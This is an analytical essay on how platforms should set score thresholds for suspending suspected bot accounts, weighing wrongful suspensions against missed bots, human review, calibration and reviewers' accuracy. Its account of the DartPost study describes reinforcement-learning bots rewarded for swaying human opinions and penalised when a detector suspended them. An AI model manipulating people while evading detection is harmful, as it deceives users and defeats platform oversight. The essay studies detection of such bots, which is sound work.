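| Lost contacts and speech | The suspended user and her audience | | Creators' reliance on their accounts, in Are and Briggs |
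| Lost archives | The suspended user | | By users on X and Hacker News; Google disputes it for temporary suspensions |
| Advertising fraud | Advertisers | 1.3 million rigged TV boxes, in Rijo | |
| Spam and scams | Other users | Reddit's daily removals; Facebook's share of abusive accounts | What users lost |
| Manipulated votes | Users and the platform | | By Digg |

A platform that considers only its own losses will greatly underestimate the cost of a wrongful suspension. Suppose it earns $50 a year in advertising from a translator who finds $2,000 of work a month through her account. If it wrongly suspends her for three months, it loses about $12.50 and she loses up to $6,000, or 480 times as much. The platform may also have to pay someone to read her appeal, but the cheapest way to reduce that expense is to make appealing harder.

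The platform's statistics may not show the mistake. If the translator never appeals, or never complains to an outside body such as Meta's Oversight Board, the platform will record her suspension as one more bot removed. The detector will then learn to suspend more people like her if the company trains it on past suspensions. If 1% of the accounts that Reddit removes each day belonged to people who had done nothing wrong, that would be 1,000 people a day, and readers could not tell from the published total.

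Publicity about a wrongful suspension can hurt the company too, as it did when developers swore off Gemini. But publicity mainly helps people with a large following or friends in the industry, so a platform that responds mostly to it will learn very little about mistakes that affect other users.

Platforms can also give too little weight to missed bots, because scam victims and cheated advertisers bear most of the losses, and fake accounts can make a site look busier than it is. A platform may therefore suspend too few accounts or too many, depending on which kind of mistake affects its managers more. At Digg, bots threatened the whole business, so managers had strong reason to ban suspicious accounts before investigating them.

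Facebook has shown that a company can estimate how many real people its detector catches by checking a sample of accounts by hand. To find out what those people lost, the company could ask everyone whose account it restores how long they were locked out, whether they lost income and whether anything was missing afterwards. The survey would miss people who never got their accounts back, including some of the worst cases, but it would give the company a figure to compare with its count of bots.

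## Which scores should lead to suspension, to human review or to no action?

A platform that knew what its mistakes cost could calculate how sure it needs to be before it suspends an account. Let W be the cost of a wrongful suspension, M the cost of a missed bot, and p the probability that an account is a bot, according to a calibrated detector. A suspension does harm only if the account belongs to a person, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Leaving the account alone has an expected cost of p × M. Suspension is the cheaper of the two when

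p > W / (W + M)

If W is 50 and M is 1, the threshold is 50/51, or about 0.98. Among accounts with exactly that score, there are 50 bots for every person, and suspending the one person does as much harm as leaving all 50 bots active.

The values of W and M are invented, but a rough ratio between them is enough to set an approximate threshold. The threshold would be 0.96 if W were 25 and 0.99 if W were 100. Differences between accounts matter more. For an account with no friends, posts or purchases, W may be no larger than M, so a probability of 0.5 is enough. For someone like the translator who finds her work through her account, W might be 500 and the threshold 0.998. A platform that uses one threshold for everybody will be too cautious with empty accounts, too quick to suspend valuable ones, or both.

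### Adding a human reviewer

Human review is worthwhile if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose reviewing one account costs 0.2, a fifth as much as missing a bot, and the reviewer is always right. Review then costs less than leaving the account alone when p × M exceeds 0.2, which means p is above 0.2. It costs less than suspension when (1 − p) × W exceeds 0.2, which means p is below 0.996. With these costs, the platform should ignore accounts below 0.2, automatically suspend those above 0.996, and send the rest to a reviewer.

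Now suppose that the reviewer makes the wrong decision on 10% of bots and 10% of people. The expected cost of a review becomes

0.2 + 0.1 × p × M + 0.1 × (1 − p) × W

and review is the best choice only between about 0.88 and 0.993. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Chance that the account is a bot | Leave alone | Suspend | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
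| 10% | 0.10 | 45 | 0.20 | 4.71 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 25 | 0.20 | 2.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Human review is a bad idea at 50%, even though the detector is least certain there, because the reviewer's opinion isn't strong enough evidence to justify suspension. She is nine times as likely to call a bot a bot as to call a person one, so if she calls an account a bot, the odds that it is one go up by a factor of nine. An account that starts at 1 to 1 reaches only 9 to 1, and a suspension needs 50 to 1, so the platform should take no action whichever answer she gives. Her verdict can justify suspension only when the odds before review are above 50/9, or a probability of about 0.85, and the cost of her time raises that threshold to 0.88.

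If the platform asks the moderator anyway and suspends every account she calls a bot, it does more than five times as much harm at 50% as it would by leaving every account alone. Nearly all of that harm falls on people she wrongly suspends. If she still missed 10% of bots but wrongly suspended only 1% of people, review would be the best choice from 0.5 to 0.994. The 10% is only an assumption, and how well people recognise bots is a separate question. But a platform that wants to review more doubtful accounts should first reduce how often its moderators mistake people for bots.

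One way to do so is to require two moderators to agree. If a second moderator checks only the accounts that the first calls bots, and their mistakes are independent, the bottom of the band falls from 0.88 to about 0.63. Assuming independence is optimistic, since both moderators see the same nearly empty profile. The second opinion can also come from software. *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection* (Yan, 2023) describes how Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, marks a post as spam after six flags. Its detection system can cast three of the six, so it speeds up a removal but can't complete one without people.

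Some accounts are never worth reviewing. If W is 0.1, as it might be for an account registered a minute ago, a wrongful suspension is a smaller loss than the time spent on a review, and software should suspend every account that scores above about 0.09. Facebook's automatic removals at registration fit this case. A platform that can set a challenge has a fourth option, which may lead to a smaller loss than suspension, review or no action.

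### When the score isn't a probability

The rule fails if p is wrong, especially near the top of the scale, where the threshold is. If only 90% of the accounts a detector scores at 0.99 are bots, the platform still suspends them all, because 0.99 is above the 0.98 threshold. The average harm is then 5 per account, compared with 0.9 if the platform had done nothing.

Tan and colleagues calibrated their detectors with temperature scaling, which can change scores substantially. At a temperature of 2, for example, it takes the square root of the odds, so a raw score of 0.98 stands for a real probability of about 0.88. An account would need a raw score of 0.9996 to reach the 0.98 probability that justifies suspension. They also found that detectors using account features or text generally underestimated the share of bots in Twitter communities, while detectors using the follower network generally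 overestimated it. A platform that switches from one kind of detector to another but keeps its old threshold could therefore suspend far more people without intending to be stricter.

A change in the population of accounts has the same effect. On a platform where bots were rare, Marta's score of 0.83 meant a probability of about 9% that her account was a bot, which is too low to justify human review even if the reviewer never made mistakes.

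Wikipedia has published unusually detailed figures on this, although they concern edits rather than accounts. Automoderator, a tool for Wikipedia's language editions, undoes edits that a model scores as likely to need reverting. Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had estimated from the Indonesian edition that a threshold of 0.87 would give an error rate of about 1%. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, a discussion on the foundation's public task tracker, reports a test of that threshold on 4,508 edits made to the Simple English edition in a week of January 2026. Automoderator would have undone about 580 of them, or 13%, while everyone on the site, including its existing bot, had undone 509. At least 70 of Automoderator's reverts would therefore have removed edits that the community had left in place, and a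 staff member concluded that the threshold probably wasn't accurate for that edition.

The score that produces a given error rate can differ greatly between languages. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* lists the score at which the foundation's model wrongly flags 15% of good edits, a loose setting meant for showing edits to human moderators. That score was 0.26 on the Urdu edition and 0.94 on the Malay one.

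On Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation sensibly advises communities that switch on Automoderator to start with a high threshold, such as 0.99, and lower it while checking the false positives. A platform that suspends accounts could likewise begin with human review of accounts at every score, and allow automatic suspension only in score ranges where reviewers have found almost no accounts run by people.

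### A limit on false positives: ClueBot NG

The operators of ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism on the English Wikipedia, choose the highest false positive rate they will accept and set the threshold to match. They don't have to estimate how much harm a mistake does, but they must accept whatever share of vandalism the program catches at that threshold. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the rate was 0.25%, and a participant called false positives essentially inevitable. One user replied that it was discouraging to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal. The operators later settled on 0.1%, at which they said the program caught about 40% of vandalism, compared with the 55% they had reported at an older setting of 1%.

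This limit is easy to explain to users and doesn't require calibrated scores, but choosing it still implies a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% spares 855 good edits and lets through 750 more bad ones, which makes sense if undoing a good edit is at least about as harmful as missing a bad one. That assumption seems fair for edits, because the editor can restore the text and keeps her account.

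ClueBot NG's setting would be a poor one for suspensions. On the platform with a million accounts and 2% bots, a detector with the same detection and false positive rates would suspend 8,000 bots and 980 people. Bots would make up 89% of the suspended accounts, well short of the 98% that the cost rule requires when W is 50.

A fixed false positive rate also gives human moderators very different queues on different Wikipedias. At a 15% rate, editors had undone 18% of the flagged edits on the German Wikipedia and 1% on the Urdu edition, where editors undid very few edits overall. Moderators would open five or six flagged edits to find a bad one on the German edition, and about a hundred on the Urdu edition.

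### Which accounts to review first

Moderators may still not have time to open every account worth reviewing. Starting with the highest scores is right if the platform never suspends anyone without review and all missed bots do equal harm, because each review then prevents an expected harm of p × M.

Some bots do more harm (M) than others. An account with a 95% chance of being a bot and three followers may have an M of 1, while one with a 30% chance and a million followers may have an M of 40. The expected harm is 0.95 for the small account and 12 for the large one, so the moderator should review the large one first. If complicated cases take her longer, the platform should divide each account's expected harm by the minutes its review takes.

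Reviewing the highest-scoring accounts first is also wrong if software automatically suspends the most obvious bots. With a perfect reviewer and the costs used above, a review saves 0.78 when the probability that the account is a bot is 0.98, where suspension and inaction have the closest expected costs. It saves 0.30 at a probability of 0.5, and at 0.999 it costs more than it saves.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar idea on answers written by language models. They multiplied the estimated risk that an answer was wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then divided by the cost of review. Of 720 answers, half of them wrong, they could review 144. Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers as ranking by this combined score, but the combined score found about 102 that could be corrected with the available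 evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone. It left 72% of the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88% for risk alone.

Despite the improvement, the combined ranking left more harm uncorrected when Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, because many serious errors were hard to fix. They also created the errors themselves and assigned the values for impact and ease of correction, so the size of the gain may not be the same in other settings.

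Human review is most useful when an account has enough history for a moderator to tell whether it is a bot. An account with one old post may score high, but a longer look at it won't reveal much. Moderators should usually leave such an account until it is active again, and spend the time on accounts with more history.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

A ranked queue has worked in practice. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) described SybilRank, a ranking system they tried at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. Tuenti had 11 million users and 14 full-time employees inspecting suspicious accounts. Tuenti chose these accounts mainly from user reports, and only about 5% of those inspected were fake. The researchers wanted a ranking instead of a yes-or-no classifier because they thought classifiers flagged too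 many real users for a platform to suspend accounts without manual inspection.

SybilRank starts with accounts that staff have checked and found genuine, and gives them a fixed amount of "trust". In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. Fake accounts mostly befriend one another, so trust reaches them slowly, through their few friendships with real people. The process has to stop early because, if it ran until it settled, each account's trust would depend only on its number of friends and would no longer distinguish fake accounts from real ones. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result, with the lowest scores at the bottom.

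A ranking doesn't determine how far up the list a platform should go, so staff inspected 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000. In the lowest block, all 100 were fake. About 90% of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake, and above that the share dropped to about 50% and then 10%. With the costs used above, a reviewer who makes no errors should also check the blocks where about 50% of accounts are fake, while one who errs 10% of the time should stop before them.

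Cao and colleagues estimated that Tuenti would need 570 staff hours to review the lowest 200,000 accounts and find about 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours, assuming users reported them all. The calculation allows roughly ten seconds per account, which is very little time for the checks the researchers list, such as reading posts and comparing photos with the stated age.

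The sample of 100 accounts was big enough to decide where to send reviewers, but too small to justify suspending the lowest block automatically. Even if all 100 are fake, up to about 3% of the block, or 1,500 of its 50,000 accounts, could still belong to real people. To justify a threshold of 0.996, Tuenti would have needed to inspect about 750 accounts without finding a single real person.

SybilRank's targets also included fakes that people ran by hand, although most of those it found were spammers. It was weak against fakes that had befriended many real users, and because new users have few friends, the researchers put off judging very recent accounts. Boshmaf (2016) reported that Íntegro, a later system, reached up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been far lower in that comparison than the 90% found in the lowest blocks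 of 2011. A platform needs to repeat the sampling regularly, because precision measured in one year or one part of the list may not hold in another.

### Learning to defer

So far the reviewer has been assumed to be equally accurate on every account. In learning to defer, a system learns from past decisions which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a human. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such methods, describes the goal as minimising the combined harm from the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the human's mistakes on the cases it passes on. The system therefore needs data on when people do better than the machine. According to the survey, people are likely to do better on satire, for example, because they understand context. Such a system could handle an account itself, even if the account is hard for its detector to classify, when moderators usually find such accounts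 hard too.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a simpler version for content moderation. A language model decides whether a post breaks a rule and answers with one of four codes: no, yes, not enough evidence, or unclear rule. A second, much smaller model estimates the chance that the answer is right, using the probabilities the language model assigns to the codes and the confidence it reports. If the chance is below a cutoff, the post goes to a person. In tests with Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen models, this method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty. Reasoning step by step before answering made the language model's confidence less reliable.

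The two "unsure" codes are useful because they call for different responses. Bachar and colleagues would send senior reviewers the posts with too little evidence, and use the cases where the rule is unclear to improve the rules. In bot detection, the rule might be unclear for an account that posts through a scheduling app, and more evidence about the account would not settle the question.

They set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error, which they estimated from the customers a business would lose. That estimate leaves out what a wrongly treated user loses, which explains why their ratio is so far from the 0.2 and 50 used here. Their formula also counts errors twice, because it adds the cost of an error that the system misses and subtracts the same cost when a reviewer catches one. A company that copies the method should correct this first. With calibrated scores,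 counting each error once would send posts to a person when the model has less than a 36% chance of being right. Their formula would raise that threshold to 68%, and the cutoff that worked best in their trials was near 50%.

Disagreement between automated results can also show that a case needs human review. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) proposes running moderation software on two versions of the same post, one in plain English and one that mixes languages, and sending the post to review if the software chooses different actions. For bot detection, a platform could compare the results of a detector that uses text with those of one that uses logins. This would especially help people whose writing the text detector handles badly.

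Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023, or four million posts each. Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds and review whatever scores between them, however busy the reviewers are. On busy days, harmful posts stay up while they wait in a long queue. On quiet days, reviewers run out of cases, although they could have caught mistakes just outside the thresholds.

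Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only if the expected harm from relying on the software exceeds the harm from lengthening the queue, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. The range of scores sent to review therefore narrows as the queue grows. They prove that the method's average loss, compared with an ideal policy that has the same reviewers, grows with the square root of the time a post can stay visible, whereas the loss can grow in proportion to that time if software alone or humans alone handle every post. In their simulations, the method clearly beat rules that ignore the queue.

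The proof assumes that reviewers are always right, and the table above shows how much its result depends on that assumption. The principle still applies to accounts, but when the queue is full, a platform can't fairly suspend people it would have reviewed the day before. The platform should leave accounts that score below the suspension threshold active while they wait for review, or restrict them in a way that is easy to undo.

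### Looking for bots below the threshold

Moderators who see only the posts the software sends them can't find out what it misses. Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. It also distorts the software's training, because moderators label only the types of post that the software couldn't classify with confidence. Lykouris and Weng propose a separate queue for posts whose labels would be most useful for training. The queue holds one post at a time, to limit how much of the moderators' time it takes, and that post gets priority.

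To estimate how many bots it misses, a platform also needs to check accounts at random. Tuenti estimated how many fakes SybilRank had missed by sampling accounts from its whole network, but confidentiality prevented Cao and colleagues from publishing the figure.

The sample has to be large when bots are rare. In the example with a million accounts, the detector leaves 962,400 accounts unflagged, and 2,000 of them are bots. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts would contain about two bots, and finding two would be consistent with about 230 to 6,900 missed bots on the platform. It is more efficient to sample heavily just below the threshold, where missed bots are probably most common, and lightly everywhere else. The results then have to be weighted by the number of unflagged accounts in each score range.

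Reviewer errors are an even bigger problem here. A moderator who mistakes 10% of people for bots would report about 100 bots in that sample of 1,000, nearly all of them people, and the platform might lower its threshold to catch bots that don't exist. Specialists should therefore recheck every account that the first reviewer calls a bot, preferably with login and device data that the first reviewer lacked. They should also recheck a sample of the accounts that software suspended automatically, in the same way.

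## How well do people recognise bots?

The calculations above assumed a reviewer who misjudges 10% of bots and 10% of people. In experiments, people have been about that accurate when the bots were crude or the real users had full, lively profiles. They have done much worse against bots built to pass as human, and in some tests their judgments were almost useless.

### Crude bots and convincing ones

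The best results come from the oldest study. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) showed real and fake profiles from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren to experienced testers, students and crowd workers, who do small online jobs for a few cents each. Hardly anyone mistook a real person for a fake. The experienced testers also caught nearly all the fakes, while crowd workers missed more of them and made more mistakes as they went on.

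But the fakes were fairly easy to recognise. For the Facebook fakes, the researchers chose profiles whose pictures also appeared elsewhere on the web and which disappeared from the site within six weeks, probably because Facebook removed them. The real American users had an average of 185 photos, and the fakes had 10.

In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues tested how well people recognised much more convincing bots. A losing candidate for mayor of Rome had hired a marketing firm that ran almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. Each had a stolen photo, a short biography and thousands of followers, and posted a few quotations or songs a day. All of them retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes.

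Cresci and colleagues hired 247 crowd workers who had passed a test on easy accounts. Three workers judged each account, and the majority decided. They recognised 91% of old-fashioned spambots but only 24% of the newer kind, and mistook 8% of real users for bots. Of the candidate's bots alone, they recognised 8%, so they were no more likely to call one of these accounts a bot than a real person's account.

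The workers failed because they judged one account at a time, and no single account looked suspicious. The researchers had found the bots by comparing many timelines. One program turns each account's actions into a string of letters, then looks for long stretches that several accounts share. It found 97% of the candidate's bots with a precision of 98%. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, since the researchers had also used similarities between accounts to decide which ones were bots. A moderator who sees only one profile is unlikely to recognise the bots in a campaign like this, so the queue should show her similar accounts side by side.

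To be surer which accounts were bots, Kolomeets, Tushkanova and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evaluation*, paid three traders for likes on the Russian network VKontakte and recorded which accounts delivered them. Then 62 students who had attended lectures on bot detection judged a mixture of these accounts and ordinary ones. They recognised 84% of the cheapest bots, 79% of the next grade and 56% of the accounts that people probably ran by hand for money. They recognised only 41% of the accounts sold as high quality, which is less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

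The high-quality accounts had belonged to real users before somebody stole or bought them. Under the definition used here, an account that a person operates for pay isn't a bot, so it was reasonable for students to answer "user". A platform would still want to catch these accounts, but it should not ask its moderators whether the accounts are automated.

How often the students mistook real people for bots depended heavily on which accounts they saw. They called only 7.5% of accounts bots when the owners were university students whose professor had confirmed their identities, but 61% when the accounts were picked at random from the whole network, many of them empty. Nobody had checked the random accounts, so some may really have been bots. But the students seem to have made the same mistake as Botometer, which also gave high scores to accounts with little on them.

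| Test | Bots called bots | People called bots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci and colleagues, old-fashioned spambots | 91% | 8% | 11 |
| Cresci and colleagues, newer spambots | 24% | 8% | 2.9 |
| Cresci and colleagues, the candidate's bots | 8% | 8% | 1.0 |
| Kolomeets and colleagues, bots among confirmed students | 70% | 7.5% | 9.3 |
| Kolomeets and colleagues, bots among random accounts | 66% | 61% | 1.1 |

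The ratio is the number by which a verdict of "bot" should multiply the odds that the account is one. The hypothetical reviewer described earlier had a ratio of 9, which the participants reached only in the easy tests. If a platform requires odds of 50 to 1 before it suspends an account, a verdict with a ratio of 2.9 is enough only if the account was already about 94% likely to be a bot.

*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, describes crowdsourced bot detection as slow, expensive and hard to scale, but still useful for building labelled datasets. Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. Cresci and colleagues paid $410 for three opinions on each of 4,428 accounts, or about nine cents an account. Because crowdsourced labels contain mistakes, Kolomeets and colleagues recommend buying bots from traders instead.

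### Accounts run by language models

People have been no better at recognising bots that use language models. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* describes an experiment in which people and AI bots discussed politics on a private Mastodon server for three rounds of four days each. The participants knew that some accounts were bots, but 58% of their guesses about whether an account was a person or a bot were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

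People may recognise AI-run accounts more easily by their behaviour than by their writing. *SimSpark* (2025) tested AI agents that act out a simulated daily life before they post. Twenty-five young adults struggled to tell these agents from real users, but another 25 readily recognised agents without the simulated social habits. These groups are too small to show how large the difference is.

Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, gave 710 players up to two minutes to find ten bot comments in a simulated discussion. Almost half of them (47%) accused at least as many real people as bots. PPC Land reports that the game first ran at an exhibition in Milan in May 2026. The results are weak evidence about moderators, who can take longer and look at a whole account.

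None of these tests used a platform's own moderators, but Mink, Wei and colleagues set a task closer to moderation when they asked 695 people to judge whether LinkedIn profiles were real or AI-generated. Participants' answers depended partly on the identity of the person in the profile, whether they shared that identity, and which parts of the profile they saw. They relied on their ideas of how AI and attackers behave and what a typical profile looks like, which puts unusual but real users at risk of being judged fake.

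Professional moderators may be better at recognising bots, especially if they can see login and device data. A platform can test this by adding accounts whose status it knows to the moderators' queue. Cresci and colleagues used such accounts to screen their workers. The test accounts should include recently bought bots and real users who rarely post, or the test will be too easy.

### Five days on DartPost

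The most detailed recent test is *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, a March 2026 paper by La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues. It uses data from an experiment on DartPost, a Twitter-like research site. The organisers recruited 225 crowd workers, 86 of whom took an active part, and added 80 bots in four campaigns on subjects such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food.

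The bots used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. They received rewards for gaining human followers and changing opinions, and a penalty when an automatic detector suspended them. Participants were supposed to use the site for at least half an hour a day for five days and, at the end of each day, list the accounts they suspected were bots. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, but nobody told them which reports were right, and their accuracy did not improve.

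La Gatta and colleagues pooled the reports, giving more weight to reporters with a higher F1, a score that combines precision and recall. They counted an account as a bot if its reporters' combined weight was at least that of one average reporter. This method had a precision of 0.672 and a recall of 0.513.

Those figures are too favourable because each person was weighted by how well they had done on the same accounts, which a platform wouldn't know in advance. With equal weights, precision was 0.575 and recall was 0.525.

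Bots were also far more common in the evaluation than on a real platform. The paper describes the human results as covering all 305 accounts, but the reported accuracies fit only if 166 were counted, namely the 80 bots and the 86 active people. One detector flagged every account as a bot and had a precision of 0.513, so bots also made up about half the accounts in its test.

On that reading, participants reported 42 of the 80 bots and 31 of the 86 active people, so a bot was only 1.5 times as likely to be reported as a person. Weighting the reports improved this to 41 bots and 20 people, which made a bot 2.2 times as likely to be reported. At those rates, if bots made up 2% of accounts, only about 4% of the reported accounts would be bots.

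However, the recall may understate how well participants could recognise active bots. Each campaign started with five active bots and kept 15 in reserve to replace suspended ones. Bots that stayed in reserve gave people almost nothing to notice.

The participants' skill seemed to vary with language and education. Native English speakers had an F1 of 0.52, and the others had 0.15. The 14 people without a master's degree scored 0.54, and the 72 with one scored 0.07. If these are averages over participants, the education figures imply an overall average of about 0.15, while the figures for men and women imply 0.45. They can't both be right, so these figures are a poor basis for choosing moderators. The language gap is worth testing again, because many moderators may have to judge accounts in their second language.

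### Did people improve the detectors?

Before La Gatta and colleagues trained the detectors on data from the experiment, the detectors and the pooled human reports agreed on 46% to 55% of accounts, about what chance would produce. They conclude that people and software detect different bots and so complement each other. That may be true, but two inaccurate classifiers would also agree about half the time. The best of these detectors classified only 56% of accounts correctly, and one labelled every account a bot.

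A better test of human reports is whether they improve detectors that already work. The researchers trained the detectors on some of the DartPost accounts, tested them on the rest, and combined their scores in a weighted average. The combined score had a precision of 0.831 and a recall of 0.675. Adding the human reports raised precision to 0.871 and left recall unchanged.

Both versions caught 54 of the 80 bots, but the version with human reports wrongly flagged 8 people instead of 11. This could reduce wrongful suspensions, but the difference is only three people. If the reports changed nothing else, chance alone would move all three results in the same direction one time in four, as often as three coin tosses all land on the same side.

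The paper also recommends "Meta Voting", which takes a vote within every possible subgroup of people and detectors and then a vote among the results. It reports an F1 of 0.801 for this method, with a precision of 0.741 and a recall of 0.746. These figures can't all be right, because F1 can't be higher than the average of precision and recall, even when the scores are averaged over several rounds of testing. If the precision and recall are right, F1 was at most 0.744, slightly below the 0.749 that one language model achieved alone.

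Even the better combination wrongly flagged 8 of 86 active people, or 9%, which is far too many for automatic suspension. The results support only the use that La Gatta and colleagues suggest, which is choosing accounts for moderators to review.

### Politics and suspicion

People also notice some bots more readily than others. In *Duped by Bots*, Kenny and colleagues (2022) asked participants whether each of 50 Twitter personas was a human or a bot. They separated sensitivity, the ability to tell bots from people, from the general tendency to answer "bot". For example, someone who answers "bot" for 50% of bots and 31% of people is as sensitive as someone who does so for 69% of bots and 50% of people, but is less inclined to answer "bot".

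Participants had a modest ability to tell bots from people and leaned towards answering "human". They did better when the persona held opposing political views, which suggests that they were less critical of personas who shared their views. Those with more experience of social media did worse. The study had no confirmed labels and relied on the agreement of two machine-learning models, so it measured how closely participants' answers matched the models' classifications.

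An accusation may also have little to do with automation. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) cites research by Assenmacher and colleagues, who found that Twitter users increasingly called each other bots to discredit and dehumanise opponents in political arguments. If these users also file reports, the review queue will partly reflect which side is angrier.

Elmas studied the accounts that people looked up on Botometer, a more private way of acting on suspicion. He removed bulk queries by researchers and programs, which left about 1.2 million checks of 835,000 Twitter accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. Most of the accounts were checked only once.

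These accounts were older and had more followers than the new, empty accounts that people usually imagine as bots. The median account was almost four years old and had 591 followers, compared with two years and 154 followers for Twitter accounts in general. Usernames with a long string of digits, like Marta's, were barely more common than usual (9.6% against 8.8%). Politics, cryptocurrency and promotion were overrepresented. Fan accounts were rare, even though many of them post constantly and repeat themselves, although English speakers did much of the checking and may seldom have come across Korean pop fans.

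The accounts users suspected also changed with the news. Elmas counted 1,859 occasions when at least five users checked the same account on one day. In the largest, on 5 August 2022, 217 users checked Elon Musk's account during his legal fight with Twitter over how many bots it had. His bot score was 0.30. In October 2022, after Musk blamed a "bot attack" for the result of his poll on a peace plan for Ukraine, groups of users checked Ukrainian and Russian-language political accounts.

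Only 16.5% of all checked accounts scored 0.8 or more on Botometer, which people conventionally read as bot-like. Among accounts that a crowd suspected, the share was 28.3%. Crowds therefore agreed with Botometer more often than individuals did, but given the tool's record, this does not show that the crowds were right.

Suspensions provide a more independent check. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3% of the 801 accounts that had drawn a crowd, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts in general. The difference remained after Elmas adjusted for bot score, followers and political content. But most of the 801 were not suspended, and the platform may have suspended the others for reasons other than automation, or because the same crowd reported them.

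### What a user report is worth

A user report is a weak reason to inspect an account. Tuenti's staff, who worked mainly from user reports, found that only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake.

Accounts that are reported as bots more often aren't always more likely to be bots. In one part of their paper, La Gatta and colleagues find that 47% of accounts with one report were bots, rising to 63% with two and 86% with four, though only seven accounts had exactly four. Elsewhere in the paper, the share changes little as the minimum number of reports rises, from 58% for at least one to 67% for at least three and 61% for at least five. The account totals behind the two sets of figures don't match. In the second set, participants reported nine of the 86 active people at least five times.

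A platform that suspends accounts after a fixed number of reports would therefore suspend some people whom many users dislike or find odd. Reports are most useful when each reporter judged the account separately. If five people report an account after reading the same angry post, the platform learns little more than it would from one report.

A lack of reports is not good evidence that an account is human, either. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 DartPost bots, and the Roman candidate's bots had persuaded real users to talk to them.

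Platforms can make user reports more useful by tracking which users are usually right. They should measure accuracy on earlier cases that specialists have checked, not on the accounts now in dispute. They can also ask users for their reasons. Some Botometer users who labelled an account a bot or a partly automated "cyborg" said that it acted together with other accounts or sent scripted private messages. Moderators can check such claims, which may concern something the detector never examined.

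Retraining a detector on user reports is riskier. On DartPost, it raised one language model's F1 score by 20% on the fourth day but lowered it on the second and third days. Retraining can also bias the detector against accounts whose politics its users dislike.

Suppose a detector gives an account a 10% chance of being a bot, and someone then reports it. With the DartPost ratio of 1.5, the chance rises to about 14%. With the higher ratio of 2.2, it rises to about 20%, which in the earlier cost example is barely enough to justify a review by a moderator who never makes mistakes.

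## Do reviewers correct the detector or follow it?

On the platform with a million accounts, the detector flagged 18,000 bots and 19,600 people. If moderators review every flag and wrongly confirm 10% of the people as bots, the platform suspends 1,960 people. If seeing the detector's score leads moderators to confirm 40%, the platform suspends 7,840. They would probably confirm more of the bots too, but if that share rose from 90% to 95%, the platform would suspend 900 more bots and 5,880 more people.

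The error rate could rise from 10% to 40% for two reasons. People are in the queue because they resemble bots, so a moderator who misjudges 10% of ordinary users may misjudge many more of these, even without seeing a score. Or the moderator might have recognised from Marta's posts that she was a person, but trusted the 0.83 at the top of the screen more than her own reading. This second mistake is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Automation bias can also make moderators overlook bots that the detector didn't flag.

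Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake: they distrust the detector too much and overrule it when it is right. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than they do. A moderator who reviews 240 accounts a day from this queue will see about 125 false positives, and may start clearing accounts without reading them.

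### Experiments on moderation

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested an early approach in which people set rules in advance instead of reviewing individual comments. Most of the 240 crowd workers chose keywords to mark when to trust a model that detects toxic comments, and the model's verdicts counted only for comments containing those words. The rest wrote rules that reported every comment containing a given word, as Reddit's AutoModerator can.

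The keywords made the model more precise. They also beat the simple rules on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, but not on Reddit comments. Moderators could likewise trust a bot detector on accounts a few minutes old and ignore it on dormant ones. Lai and colleagues had also tried a version of their model on a real Reddit forum, but its moderators asked them to shut it down because it produced too many false positives.

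*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people follow bad advice from an AI. The researchers asked 450 ordinary users in Germany, not moderators, to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. Each person who had help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

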